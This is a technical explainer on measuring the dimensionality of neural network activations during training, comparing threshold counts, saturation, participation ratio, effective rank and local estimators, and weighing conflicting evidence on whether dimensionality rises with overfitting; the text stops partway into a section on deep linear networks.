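# How the dimensionality of a neural network's activations changes during training, and what it says about generalisation

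## How do you count the dimensions of a network's activations?

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The weights start random, and training adjusts them step by step so that the network's outputs better match a set of examples. The numbers that a layer outputs for one input, one per unit, are its activations for that input. A layer of 4,096 units produces 4,096 activations, which researchers often treat as a single point in a space with 4,096 axes. Ten thousand images then produce a cloud of ten thousand points.

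A cloud of activations rarely fills its space. It may be long in a few directions, thin in others and almost flat in the rest. Its dimensionality is the number of directions in which it extends appreciably. This number changes as the network trains, and several research groups have tried to use that change to tell whether the network is learning something that will hold for new data. But researchers use "dimensionality" for at least half a dozen quantities, and some of these can rise while others fall on the same activations.

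A classifier sorts inputs into classes such as "cat" or "truck", and each training example has a label giving its supposedly correct class. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network classifies correctly, and test accuracy is the same share on examples held back from training. A network generalises if it does well on the held-back examples. It overfits when its fit to the training data keeps improving while its test performance stalls or falls.

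### From a cloud of points to a list of variances

Most measures start from the covariance matrix. Suppose that N inputs produce the activation vectors $a_1, \dots, a_N$ in a layer of d units, and that their mean is $\bar a$. The covariance matrix is the d-by-d table

$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\bar a)(a_i-\bar a)^{\top}.$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix contains each unit's variance, and every other entry measures how much two units vary together. These other entries are needed because counting the units with a large variance can give the wrong number of dimensions. For example, if two units have activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) on three inputs, each unit has a variance of 1, but the three points lie on one line, so the activations vary along only one dimension.

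Principal component analysis (PCA) finds that line. Jolliffe and Cadima's review *Principal component analysis* (2016) describes the method as constructing new, uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The first principal component is the direction along which the cloud spreads most, and each later one is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones, up to d components. The components are the eigenvectors of C, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the variances along them. This sorted list of variances is called the spectrum. In the two-unit example the variances are 2 and 0, so the activations vary in only one direction. PCA doesn't use labels, so it finds the directions in which activations vary whether or not that variation helps to classify anything.

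In real layers the spectrum trails off and hardly ever reaches exactly zero. Each measure below is a different convention for how much of the tail to count.

The bluntest convention counts the components whose variance exceeds a fixed value θ:

$$n_\theta = \#\{\,j : \lambda_j > \theta\,\}.$$

In *Principal Component Networks*, Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020) used this threshold count, which they call "effective dimensionality", with a cut-off of 0.1 to track a small image classifier as it overfitted. The cut-off θ is hard to choose because it has the units of a squared activation and no natural value.

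A relative cut-off avoids that problem. Shenk, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations*, take the smallest number k of components that together hold 99% of the total variance, and divide it by the size of the layer:

$$s = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad k = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{j\le m}\lambda_j \ge 0.99\sum_{j}\lambda_j\Big\}.$$

Saturation is the fraction of a layer's available directions that its activations occupy. It runs from near 0 to 1, and a wide layer can occupy more directions than a narrow one yet have lower saturation. Two details of the procedure affect comparisons with other work. Shenk and colleagues measure the sums before the nonlinear function, whereas most other studies measure the values after it. In convolutional layers, each small filter is applied at every position of an image and produces a map of values. Shenk and colleagues first average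 each map to one number, which discards any variation in where a feature occurs.

The participation ratio does without a cut-off altogether:

$$PR = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If D components have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe it as a soft count in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. Adding another component with a tiny variance hardly changes the participation ratio, but it increases the rank of the matrix (the number of non-zero variances) by one.

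Effective rank is also a soft count, but it gives the tail more weight. It treats each component's share of the total variance, $p_j = \lambda_j / \sum_i \lambda_i$, as a probability, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$ER = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

Again, D equal variances give a dimension of D. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) computes this version for language models and calls it RankMe. The original RankMe, introduced in *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), normalises the singular values of the activation matrix instead of the variances. For centred activations, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots flattens the spectrum, so the original RankMe gives a larger number for the same data.

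Li and colleagues also describe the whole shape of the spectrum with one number. In language models they find that the variances roughly follow a power law,

$$\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha},$$

which appears as a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. A small α means a slow decay and many directions in use; a large α means that a few directions hold nearly everything. In a layer of 1,000 units, an exact power law with α = 1 has a participation ratio of about 34, and one with α = 2 has a participation ratio of about 2.5. The direction of this scale is easy to forget when reading plots: when α goes up, dimensionality goes down.

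### One spectrum, several answers

Consider a layer of ten units with variances 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 along its first four components and 0.05 along each of the other six. The total variance is 7.8. With θ = 0.1, the threshold count is 4. The first four components hold 7.5 of the 7.8, or 96%, and passing 99% takes five of the small ones, so the 99% rule gives 9 dimensions and saturation is 0.9. The participation ratio is 7.8² / 21.265, or about 2.9, and the effective rank is about 3.8. The same activations therefore have roughly three, four or nine dimensions, depending on the measure.

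Doubling every activation leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged but quadruples the variances, because variance scales with the square of the activations. The six small variances rise from 0.05 to 0.2, which puts them above the threshold, so the threshold count jumps from 4 to 10. Growth of a little over 41% would cause the same jump. The other measures don't change, because each depends only on ratios between variances.

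A network's activations can grow without changing what it computes. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Doubling a ReLU layer's incoming weights and constants doubles its activations, and halving its outgoing weights then keeps the network's outputs the same. A rising threshold count can therefore come from new directions or larger activations, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

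Scale-free measures can also mislead, because they can fall even when no component loses variance. If the largest variance in the original spectrum grows from 4 to 40 and the other nine stay the same, the participation ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.2, and the number of components needed for 99% of the variance drops from 9 to 4.

| Measure | Original spectrum | All activations doubled | Largest variance ×10 |
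| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold count, θ = 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank, from variances | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 6.9 | 6.9 | 4.3 |

The participation ratio is also less sensitive than the effective rank to a tail of small components. Deleting the six small components from the original spectrum lowers the participation ratio by about 0.2 and the effective rank by about 0.65. If overfitting appears as many weak directions, roughly as Waleffe and Rekatsinas propose, the participation ratio is poorly suited to detecting it. The threshold count is sensitive to these directions, but it also responds to changes of scale.

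### Curved data and local dimension

The measures so far count how many flat dimensions a cloud of data fills, but data can also lie along a curve. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, a review for neuroscientists, therefore distinguish intrinsic dimension from embedding dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a point in the data, and the embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions that the data explore. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it. Its embedding dimension is two if the ring is flat and three or more if it is warped. A fixed intrinsic dimension places no general limit on the embedding dimension. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) includes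 a proof that the activity of even simple recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, can fill ever more linear dimensions as neurons are added, while the number of underlying variables stays the same.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters already in the current line. They averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components held 95% of the variance, and within those six dimensions the points formed a single twisting curve. PCA therefore gives six dimensions even though only one quantity, the character count, varies. The model uses the extra dimensions, since its line break changed when the researchers replaced the activations within the six-dimensional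 subspace with those for a different count. By their account, a straight line would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough and 150 perpendicular directions would be far more than needed, so the model represents the count as a curve that ripples through a few dimensions.

A rise in the number of linear dimensions during training may mean that the network has begun to represent something new, or that it has bent an existing curve to make nearby values easier to tell apart.

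Local measures look only at the neighbourhood of each point, where a smooth curve is nearly straight. They rest on how volume grows. Double the radius around a point and you find about twice as many neighbours if the data lie on a line, four times as many on a sheet and eight times as many in a solid. In D dimensions the number grows as $r^D$, so two counts at two radii are enough to solve for D. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) carries this over to a continuous distribution. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point x. Then

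$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

the proportional growth in neighbours per proportional growth in radius. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, estimate it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ between x and its k nearest neighbours, the farthest of which lies at $r_{\max}$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_{\max}}\right)^{-1}.$$

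The formula works because most of a ball's volume lies near its surface in high dimensions, so neighbours tend to sit close to the maximum distance. The estimate is 1 when the geometric mean of the neighbours' distances is 37% of the maximum, and about 9.5 when it is 90%. Doubling all the activations doesn't change the estimate, because the formula uses only ratios of distances.

A related estimator, TwoNN, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. For each point $i$, it takes the ratio $\mu_i$ of the second neighbour's distance to the first's. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension from $N$ points is then $N / \sum_i \ln \mu_i$. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) used TwoNN in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* to measure how far local and linear estimates can differ. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, about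 200 principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance, while the TwoNN estimate was about 18. To check that the difference came from curvature rather than the estimator, they generated Gaussian data with the same covariances but no curved structure. The TwoNN estimate on these data was two orders of magnitude larger and kept growing as they added points.

Local measures depend on the scale at which one looks, so they do not simply give the "true" dimension where PCA fails. In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) give the example of a sheet of paper, which has three dimensions at the scale of its molecules and two at the scale of handwriting, however one crumples it. They therefore report one estimate from nearest neighbours and another from distances along the surface of the data, and the two can differ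 for the same layer. Uneven stretching can also mislead these estimators. Multiplying one coordinate of a many-dimensional surface by a large factor makes it look one-dimensional to them (*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, 2023), and a later layer that merely undoes the stretch will then appear to add dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues also warn that TwoNN underestimates the dimension once the real value passes about 20, so they treat larger estimates as lower bounds.

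### What a limited sample does to the numbers

Researchers compute the spectrum from the activations for a sample of inputs, and N points can reveal at most N − 1 directions. Two points define a line and three define a plane, however many axes the space has. Waleffe and Rekatsinas computed their PCA statistics from 5,000 training images in a layer with 8,192 units, so at least 3,193 of the measured variances had to be zero.

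Well below that ceiling, small samples still distort the estimates. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio, valid when all the quantities are large and the activation vectors have similar lengths:

$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{D}.$$

Here N is the number of inputs, M is the number of recorded units, and D is the value that unlimited inputs and units would give. The term in M matters mostly for brain recordings, where electrodes reach only some of the neurons, because every unit in an artificial network can be recorded. Suppose that all units are recorded, so that this term can be ignored, and that a layer's participation ratio grows from 50 to 500 during training. With 100 inputs, the measured values would be about 33 and 83, which is growth by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10. The bias is larger when the dimensionality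 is higher, so it understates the changes that studies of training try to measure.

The error arises because the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio are both averages of products of activations taken from several inputs. In a small sample, many of those products use the same input more than once, and an input is perfectly correlated with itself. Chun and colleagues correct for this by averaging only over products whose inputs and units are all distinct. They tried the corrected estimator on Llama 3, an open language model, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When they used a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate fell well below the corrected one at every layer, but it kept the same overall rise and fall from layer to layer. In older studies that held the sample size fixed, the order of the measurements is therefore more trustworthy than their sizes.

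Errors in the individual points, by contrast, can raise the measured dimension. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each point is the average of a token's activations over many contexts (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each average is slightly off. These errors are spread about equally over all directions, so they add a small constant to every variance, and in a wide layer the total can be large. If the worked example's ten components are placed in a layer of 1,000 units, adding 0.01 to the variance in every direction raises the participation ratio from 2.9 to almost 15, while the threshold count at 0.1 stays at 4. *Through the Looking Glass* also reports that the size of this error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs that began from different random seeds, so it can create apparent differences between models. The remedy is to split the contexts into two halves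 and compute the covariance between the two sets of averages, since errors that are independent in the two halves average out.

LID has both problems. Ma and colleagues look for neighbours within random batches of 128 points, because searching the full data set is slow. A point's nearest neighbours are farther away in a batch than in the full data, so the estimate describes a coarser scale, and values from different batch sizes are not comparable. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN substantially overestimates the dimension of artificial data when the points' positions contain random errors. These errors move points off the surface in every direction, and at very short distances they account for most of the differences between points.

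### Three things called noise

Papers on this subject often describe extra directions as noise, and they do not always mean the same thing.

"Noise" can refer to wrong labels. In one set-up, Ma and colleagues pick 40% of the training images at random and replace each one's label with one of the nine incorrect labels. Label noise is convenient for experiments because the images are unchanged and the errors are known exactly. A network can reach perfect training accuracy on such data only by learning the wrong labels.

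A finite training set also contains accidental patterns, even when every label is right. If most of the horses in a few thousand photographs happen to stand near a fence, then "fence" helps to fit the training labels but is of little use on new photographs. Waleffe and Rekatsinas mean something like this when they attribute late directions to "meaningless noise", since their training images had the ordinary labels. Accidental patterns are much harder to study than wrong labels because no one has a list of them. A direction is a signal direction if it helps on inputs the network has not seen, and a noise direction if it helps to fit only the training labels.

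The remaining usage concerns variance that has no effect on the output. Suppose the last hidden layer has 512 units and the network chooses among ten classes. Each class score is a weighted sum of the 512 activations, so at most ten directions can affect the scores, and the activations can vary along the other 502 without changing any of them. Recanatesi and colleagues call such directions task-irrelevant. Variance along them neither helps nor harms accuracy, on old inputs or new ones, so it is neither signal nor noise in the sense just defined, but PCA still includes it in the dimension count. Earlier layers may have no such directions, because the next layer may have as many units.

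## Does dimensionality rise when a network overfits?

The idea that directions appearing late in training are noise comes from a short experiment by Waleffe and Rekatsinas. They wanted to shrink wide networks early in training, so they needed to know how many directions a layer's activations occupy as the network learns. The number of directions rose fast once the network was overfitting. Other groups have tracked dimensionality through training with other measures, and several saw no such rise.

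### The Conv4 experiment

The network, Conv4, has four convolutional layers followed by three dense layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. Waleffe and Rekatsinas trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels square. Ten thousand of the photographs form the test set, and the researchers set aside another 5,000 as a validation set to monitor training. The convolutional part of the network outputs 128 maps of 8 by 8 values, or 8,192 activations per photograph. These are the input to the first dense layer, which holds more than 86% of the network's weights, so this was the natural place to measure.

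After each epoch, they computed the threshold count (θ = 0.1) from 5,000 randomly chosen training images. They deliberately kept training past the peak in validation accuracy, for up to 20 epochs, and ran the experiment five times.

They divide the result into three regions. Up to epoch two, the threshold count grew slowly to about 50, while test accuracy climbed to 70%. From epoch two to epoch five, the count rose to about 200 and test accuracy reached its peak of 75%. After epoch five, the count climbed rapidly and training accuracy kept improving, but test accuracy improved no further.

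Waleffe and Rekatsinas write that all the directions that appear after epoch five "are overfitting to meaningless noise". They are less certain about the 150 or so that appear between epochs two and five, but "conjecture that these directions are mainly noise" because the gap between training and test accuracy widened during those epochs. They suggest that the remaining gain in test accuracy could have come from fine-tuning the weights attached to the first 50 directions. They also leave open whether even the high-variance directions correspond to transferable features or to statistical noise.

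The evidence for both statements is timing. Test accuracy had stopped improving when the directions after epoch five appeared, so they brought no net gain, which is a fair reason to doubt that many of them were useful. It doesn't show that the network used them to fit the training labels, because variance can also grow along directions that hardly affect the output. The case for the middle region is weaker, because test accuracy rose there from 70% to 75%, removing a sixth of the test errors, and either the old directions or the new ones could have been responsible.

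In a second experiment in the same paper, Waleffe and Rekatsinas varied the width of a layer and measured dimensionality only after training. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and stopped when validation accuracy had converged. With 450 hidden units, the network reached its peak test accuracy of 98%, and its activations had a variance above 0.1 in just over 40 directions. So a network that generalises well can leave most of a wide layer unused. Because they stopped these runs at convergence, the experiment gives no information about overfitting.

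The cut-off of 0.1 also means different things in the two experiments. The MNIST network used sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25. Conv4 used ReLU units, whose activations have no upper limit.

### Saturation levels off

Shenk and colleagues had studied overfitting a year earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. They began with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. During training, they tracked that layer's saturation and the validation loss. Training reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, and the validation loss is that measure on the validation images. Saturation rose as the validation loss fell, and both settled at about the same time. The researchers interpreted rising dimensionality as a sign that the network was still learning.

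They then trained small dense classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, with 128 units in the first layer and between 8 and 128 in the second. Saturation in the second layer again rose as the validation loss fell. When the networks began to overfit and the validation loss rose, saturation had nearly settled, although the training loss was still falling. Shenk and colleagues concluded that overfitting is "not related to the dimensionality" of the region that the activations occupy, and attributed it to some difference in how the activations are arranged inside that region. They suggested that, because saturation settles before the training loss does, researchers might use it to decide when to stop training without validation data.

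Richter, Malihi and colleagues (2021) made the comparison more directly in *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training*. They trained dense networks with 256 units in the first layer and 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 in the second. They trained each network once for 8 epochs, enough for it to converge, and once for 20 epochs, enough for the validation loss to rise again. In the longer runs, the saturation curve flattened at all five widths. Richter and colleagues infer that overfitting changes the activations too subtly to affect the directions that hold 99% of the variance. Saturation also settled early in VGG networks of 11 and 19 layers, at full size and with an eighth of the filters.

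This is weaker confirmation than it looks, since Mats Richter worked on both papers and the set-ups are nearly the same. The method may also explain part of the flatness. To save memory, Shenk and colleagues update a running covariance matrix at each training step, weighting every step equally. Unless they reset it periodically, it still includes activations from the first epochs, which dampen any late change in the measured dimensionality.

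Saturation does change with the balance between the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. Richter and colleagues trained one architecture, ResNet-18, on four image collections, from MNIST to the thousand-class ImageNet, and saturation rose with the difficulty of the collection. It also rose when they removed filters from VGG networks. These results suggest that saturation measures how much of a layer the task uses. When a network starts to overfit, the task stays the same but the network fits more of the peculiarities of its training images. In these small networks, that extra fitting had no visible effect on saturation.

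### Late growth in a residual network

Janik and Witaszczyk (2020) describe a third pattern in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*. They studied ResNet-56, a deep network in which each block adds its input to its output. They measured the effective rank computed from variances, which they call effective dimension, and a second quantity, which they call complexity. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on (positive) or off (zero). Complexity is the entropy of the layer's on-off pattern, so it is high when the units switch often and independently.

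They tracked complexity and effective dimension over 100 epochs, averaging each over the last block of layers. They used several image datasets, with five random starts for each. At first, complexity rose quickly and effective dimension rose only moderately. Then effective dimension grew much faster. The first stage was usually short, and its length varied with the dataset and the random start.

This resembles the slow and then fast growth in Conv4, and larger activations can't explain it, because effective rank doesn't depend on scale. But Janik and Witaszczyk don't connect their second stage with overfitting or report when test accuracy peaked. They also measured the activations on test images, and there is no particular reason to expect directions that only encode quirks of individual training images to show up there. So at least some of the late growth reflects features that the network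 also detects in new images, though those features may not improve its answers.

The final values are consistent with the saturation results. Harder image datasets produced a higher effective dimension in the last block. So did a modified version of each dataset, in which the researchers cut every image into squares and rearranged them in one fixed pattern. This preserves local detail but disrupts the overall shape.

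The extreme case was CIFAR-10 with random labels, where nothing a network learns about the labels can help it classify new images. Three of the five networks memorised these labels, with training accuracies between 94% and 99%, and ended with the highest effective dimension of all. The other two reached only 24% and 34%, and ended with the lowest. In the three successful runs, effective dimension began to grow quickly only at around epoch 30. Janik and Witaszczyk switched off weight decay (a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero) for these runs and measured on training images, so the comparison with the ordinary runs is not exact. Still, effective dimension seems to have grown with how much the network had fitted, whether or not what it fitted could generalise.

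The dimension doesn't always grow, either. The same researchers trained highway networks, in which learned gates control how much of a layer's input passes through unchanged, at very low learning rates. The effective dimension fell to a minimum around the epoch when test loss and accuracy suddenly improved, then rose again. A small convolutional network trained very slowly on MNIST showed similar dips.

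### Why the findings can differ

The experiments differ in almost every choice that affects a dimension count.

| Study | Layer | Most directions it could show | Measure | Late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waleffe and Rekatsinas | Input to the first dense layer of Conv4 | 4,999 | Threshold count, θ = 0.1 | Rapid rise |
| Shenk and colleagues | Second layer of a dense network | 8 to 128 | Saturation | Nearly flat |
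| Richter and colleagues | Second layer of a dense network | 8 to 128 | Saturation | Flat |
| Janik and Witaszczyk | Last block of ResNet-56 | 64 | Effective rank, from variances | Rise, mostly in a second stage |

The cut-off probably matters most. Only the threshold count responds to the overall size of the activations, and a modest growth in size is enough to produce the numbers from Conv4. Suppose that the variances follow a power law, $\lambda_j = c\,j^{-\alpha}$. The number of components above θ is then

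$$n_\theta = \left(\frac{c}{\theta}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Multiplying all the activations by s multiplies c by s², and so multiplies the count by $s^{2/\alpha}$. With α = 1, doubling the activations takes the count from 50 to 200, the change Waleffe and Rekatsinas saw between epochs two and five. With α = 2, the activations would have to grow fourfold for the same increase. If the activations grow by a constant percentage per epoch, the count grows exponentially, so its growth looks slow at first and fast later even though nothing special happens when overfitting begins.

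There is good reason to expect such growth, because Conv4 was trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If there are two classes and the correct one has a score 2 higher than the other, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13. Doubling both scores leaves the predicted class unchanged but cuts the loss to about 0.02. Once a network classifies most of its training images correctly, it can therefore keep reducing the training loss by making its scores larger, and larger activations are one way to do so. Weight decay would restrain this growth. Waleffe and Rekatsinas used it for their larger networks but don't mention using it for Conv4.

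In *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, Shine, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a dense network on MNIST for 100,000 epochs and observed weight growth directly. The average absolute weight increased in all three sets of connections, although accuracy had levelled off after about 100 epochs. They also removed the effect of scale by standardising each unit's activity before running PCA at each epoch. The share of variance in the top ten components changed unevenly, dropping most sharply in the middle of training and only mildly late on. This result is weak evidence about the hidden layers, because 784 of the 994 units in the analysis were input pixels, which training can't change.

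Growth in scale can also make the validation loss rise. If the wrong class has a score 2 higher than the correct one, the loss is about 2.13, and doubling the scores raises it to about 4.02. Larger scores increase the loss from the network's existing mistakes without adding new ones. A network whose activations only grew in scale could therefore show a rising threshold count, a rising validation loss, steady test accuracy and flat saturation at the same time. This would be the simplest way to reconcile the Conv4 result with the saturation results, but no one can check it from the 2020 paper, which reports neither the total variance nor the spectrum.

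Uneven growth can also have this effect. For example, a layer might have 50 directions with a variance of 1 and another 450 with a variance of 0.05. During further training, the large variances might grow tenfold and the small ones threefold.

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold count, θ = 0.1 | 50 | 500 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 486 | 463 |
| Participation ratio | 103 | 64 |

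The threshold count rises tenfold, but the variance becomes more concentrated in the original 50 directions, and the two scale-free measures fall.

Saturation has the opposite weakness, since it can miss directions that really are new. A hundred and fifty directions, each with a variance just above 0.1, have a total variance of about 15. If the 8,192 units of the Conv4 layer had an average variance of 0.2, the layer's total would be about 1,640, and the 150 new directions could all lie within the last 1% that saturation leaves out. Such small differences might still help a network fit many training images. The flat curves therefore show only that overfitting did not change where most of the variance lay, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Shenk and colleagues drew.

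The saturation experiments on overfitting were also limited by width. Their layers had at most 128 units, and a layer can't have more directions than units. Conv4 could have thousands of directions, but a rise of several hundred could not have appeared in the dense networks even if the same process was at work in them.

Researchers also treat convolutional activations in three ways. Waleffe and Rekatsinas flatten the maps at this layer, making each position in each map a separate axis. Shenk and colleagues average each map to a single number. Janik and Witaszczyk treat each position as a separate data point, and consider this a more important difference from the saturation work than their choice of measure. Suppose one map with 64 positions responds to an edge, and each image contains the edge at exactly one position, chosen at random. The flattened activations vary along 63 directions. Averaging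 gives the same number for every image, so the averaged activations don't vary. If each position is a data point, the activations vary along one direction, according to whether the edge is present.

The dimensionality count on flattened feature maps therefore reflects a great deal of information about where features occur. The dense layer that follows in Conv4 can use that information, perhaps to recognise individual training images. Flattening the maps instead of averaging them can't explain the contrast with the overfitting experiments on saturation, because those used dense networks, which have no maps. It matters more for comparisons with the VGG and ResNet results.

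The optimiser is unlikely to explain the same contrast. Waleffe and Rekatsinas, Shenk and colleagues, and Richter and colleagues all used Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, in the experiments at issue. Janik and Witaszczyk used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with weight decay, and their measure still rose. Data preparation may have played some part. Shenk and colleagues randomly cropped and mirrored the training images, which makes individual images harder to memorise, whereas Waleffe and Rekatsinas left theirs unaltered.

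The result also depends on the layer. Recanatesi and colleagues found that training slightly raised local dimensionality in the early layers and strongly reduced it in the final ones. Conv4's count comes from the boundary between the convolutional and dense parts of the network, so it may not hold for the layers on either side.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Less is More* (2025) provides the closest recent parallel to the 2020 result. It took BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and trained it further to recognise emotions in dialogue. The training left out several aids that others had used for this task, which made the rare emotions hard to learn. After one epoch, the mean local dimension in the last layer had dropped from about 9.94 to 7.25. Over the next eight epochs it rose slowly to about 8, while the validation loss rose steeply.

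Local dimension depends on ratios of distances, so larger activations alone would not produce this rise. But the rise is little more than a quarter the size of the first drop, and it comes from a single task. The researchers propose that practitioners could watch the local dimension of the training data for signs of overfitting, without labelled validation data. Checking only for a high value would fail here, because local dimension was highest before the additional training began.

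Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, report a fall in dimensionality instead. They trained dense networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST and ResNets of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10. In both, the "effective rank" of the features fell sharply after a short initial phase, and it fell further in networks with more parameters. In the largest dense network, it fell by a factor of up to 300.

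Li and Xu's effective rank counts the variances above a cut-off, so it can be zero, whereas the entropy-based effective rank is always at least 1. In the largest ResNet, they found that most layers had an effective rank of zero. Before counting, they multiply the variances (computed without subtracting the mean) by a factor that depends on the size of the weights, to allow for how strongly later layers can amplify a difference. They also update the cut-off during training to the value that gives the tightest bound on the generalisation gap. Both steps make sense for their theory, but they mean that the count can fall even if the cloud of activations keeps its shape, either because weight decay shrinks the weights and so reduces the factor, or because the cut-off rises. The fall in effective rank is therefore open to the same objection as the rise in Conv4.

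In the largest recent survey, *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) tracked 306 networks on CIFAR-10 and thousands more on an artificial task. They measured effective rank, computed from singular values, and stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Stable rank is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. They sorted the runs by whether stable rank stayed above 1.5 throughout, fell to that level and recovered, or fell and stayed low. All three patterns occurred, and how often each did depended on the architecture, depth, optimiser and type of unit.

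These courses mostly reflect whether a network learned at all. Of 192 plain convolutional networks, 18 kept a high stable rank throughout, and all 18 failed to train because the gradients used to adjust their weights had vanished. Another plain convolutional network reached 90% test accuracy with a stable rank barely above 1, though its effective rank was above 10. In simple dense networks, runs whose dimensionality recovered had a lower average test loss than runs whose dimensionality stayed low (1.52 against 2.19), but a wider gap between test and training loss (0.68 against 0.18). Higher dimensionality thus went with both better performance on new images and a closer fit to the training images. Gowda and Mittal do not analyse what happens after test performance peaks, so their survey does not settle whether overfitting raises dimensionality.

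Newer results based on a share of the variance are also mixed. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports how many components hold 99% of the variance within each class in networks trained with different proportions of wrong labels. More wrong labels meant more components in dense networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but fewer in AlexNet, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the gradients, the per-example signals that adjust the weights, rose while networks memorised wrong labels and then collapsed. However, gradients can spread out without the activations doing the same.

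### Separating scale from new directions

None of these studies repeats the Conv4 measurement with the scale of the activations held fixed. The experiment would be cheap, as the network is small and trains for only 20 epochs. The essential step is to record the whole spectrum after each epoch, along with its sum, the total variance $T_t$. The cut-off can then move with the total:

$$\theta_t = 0.1 \times \frac{T_t}{T_2},$$

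where $T_2$ is the total variance at epoch two, when the original count stood at about 50. If the adjusted count stays near 50 while the original one climbs to 200 and beyond, most of the rise came from larger activations. If the adjusted count climbs as well, the shape of the cloud has changed.

A moving cut-off can still mislead when a few leading directions grow much faster than the rest, because they raise the total and therefore the cut-off. Plotting the spectrum on logarithmic axes guards against this, because uniform growth shifts the whole curve up without changing its shape, while new directions raise the tail relative to the head. Computing saturation and effective rank from the same spectra would show whether the older disagreement comes from the measures or from the networks.

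The measurement should cover test images as well as training images, because the two can give different results. *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in a network trained on MNIST for 15 epochs, a measure of data complexity that follows the classification error kept falling for the training images but stopped falling for the test images after the first few epochs. If Conv4's late directions encode peculiarities of individual training images, the adjusted count should rise faster on those images than on new ones. Equal growth on both, which the ResNet-56 results make plausible, would be evidence against that explanation, but it would not prove that the directions help with classification.

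Both samples need to be the same size and larger than the original 5,000 images, which were too few to reveal every direction in the layer. CIFAR-10 has enough images, with 45,000 for training after the validation split and 10,000 for testing.

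## Why would a network learn signal first and noise later?

The argument that Conv4's late directions are noise is based on when they appeared. The theory of deep linear networks strengthens this argument by offering a reason for noise to come late. A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Its layers still affect one another's training, much as they do in an ordinary network, but its equations are simple enough to solve exactly.

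### One mode at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of a single hidden layer. Let the matrix $W_1$ hold the weights from the inputs to the hidden layer, and $W_2$ those from the hidden layer to the outputs, so that the network computes $y = W_2W_1x$. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the squared error. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, which researchers can arrange by rescaling the data. Everything the network can learn is then contained in one matrix, which records how strongly each output goes with each input across the training set:

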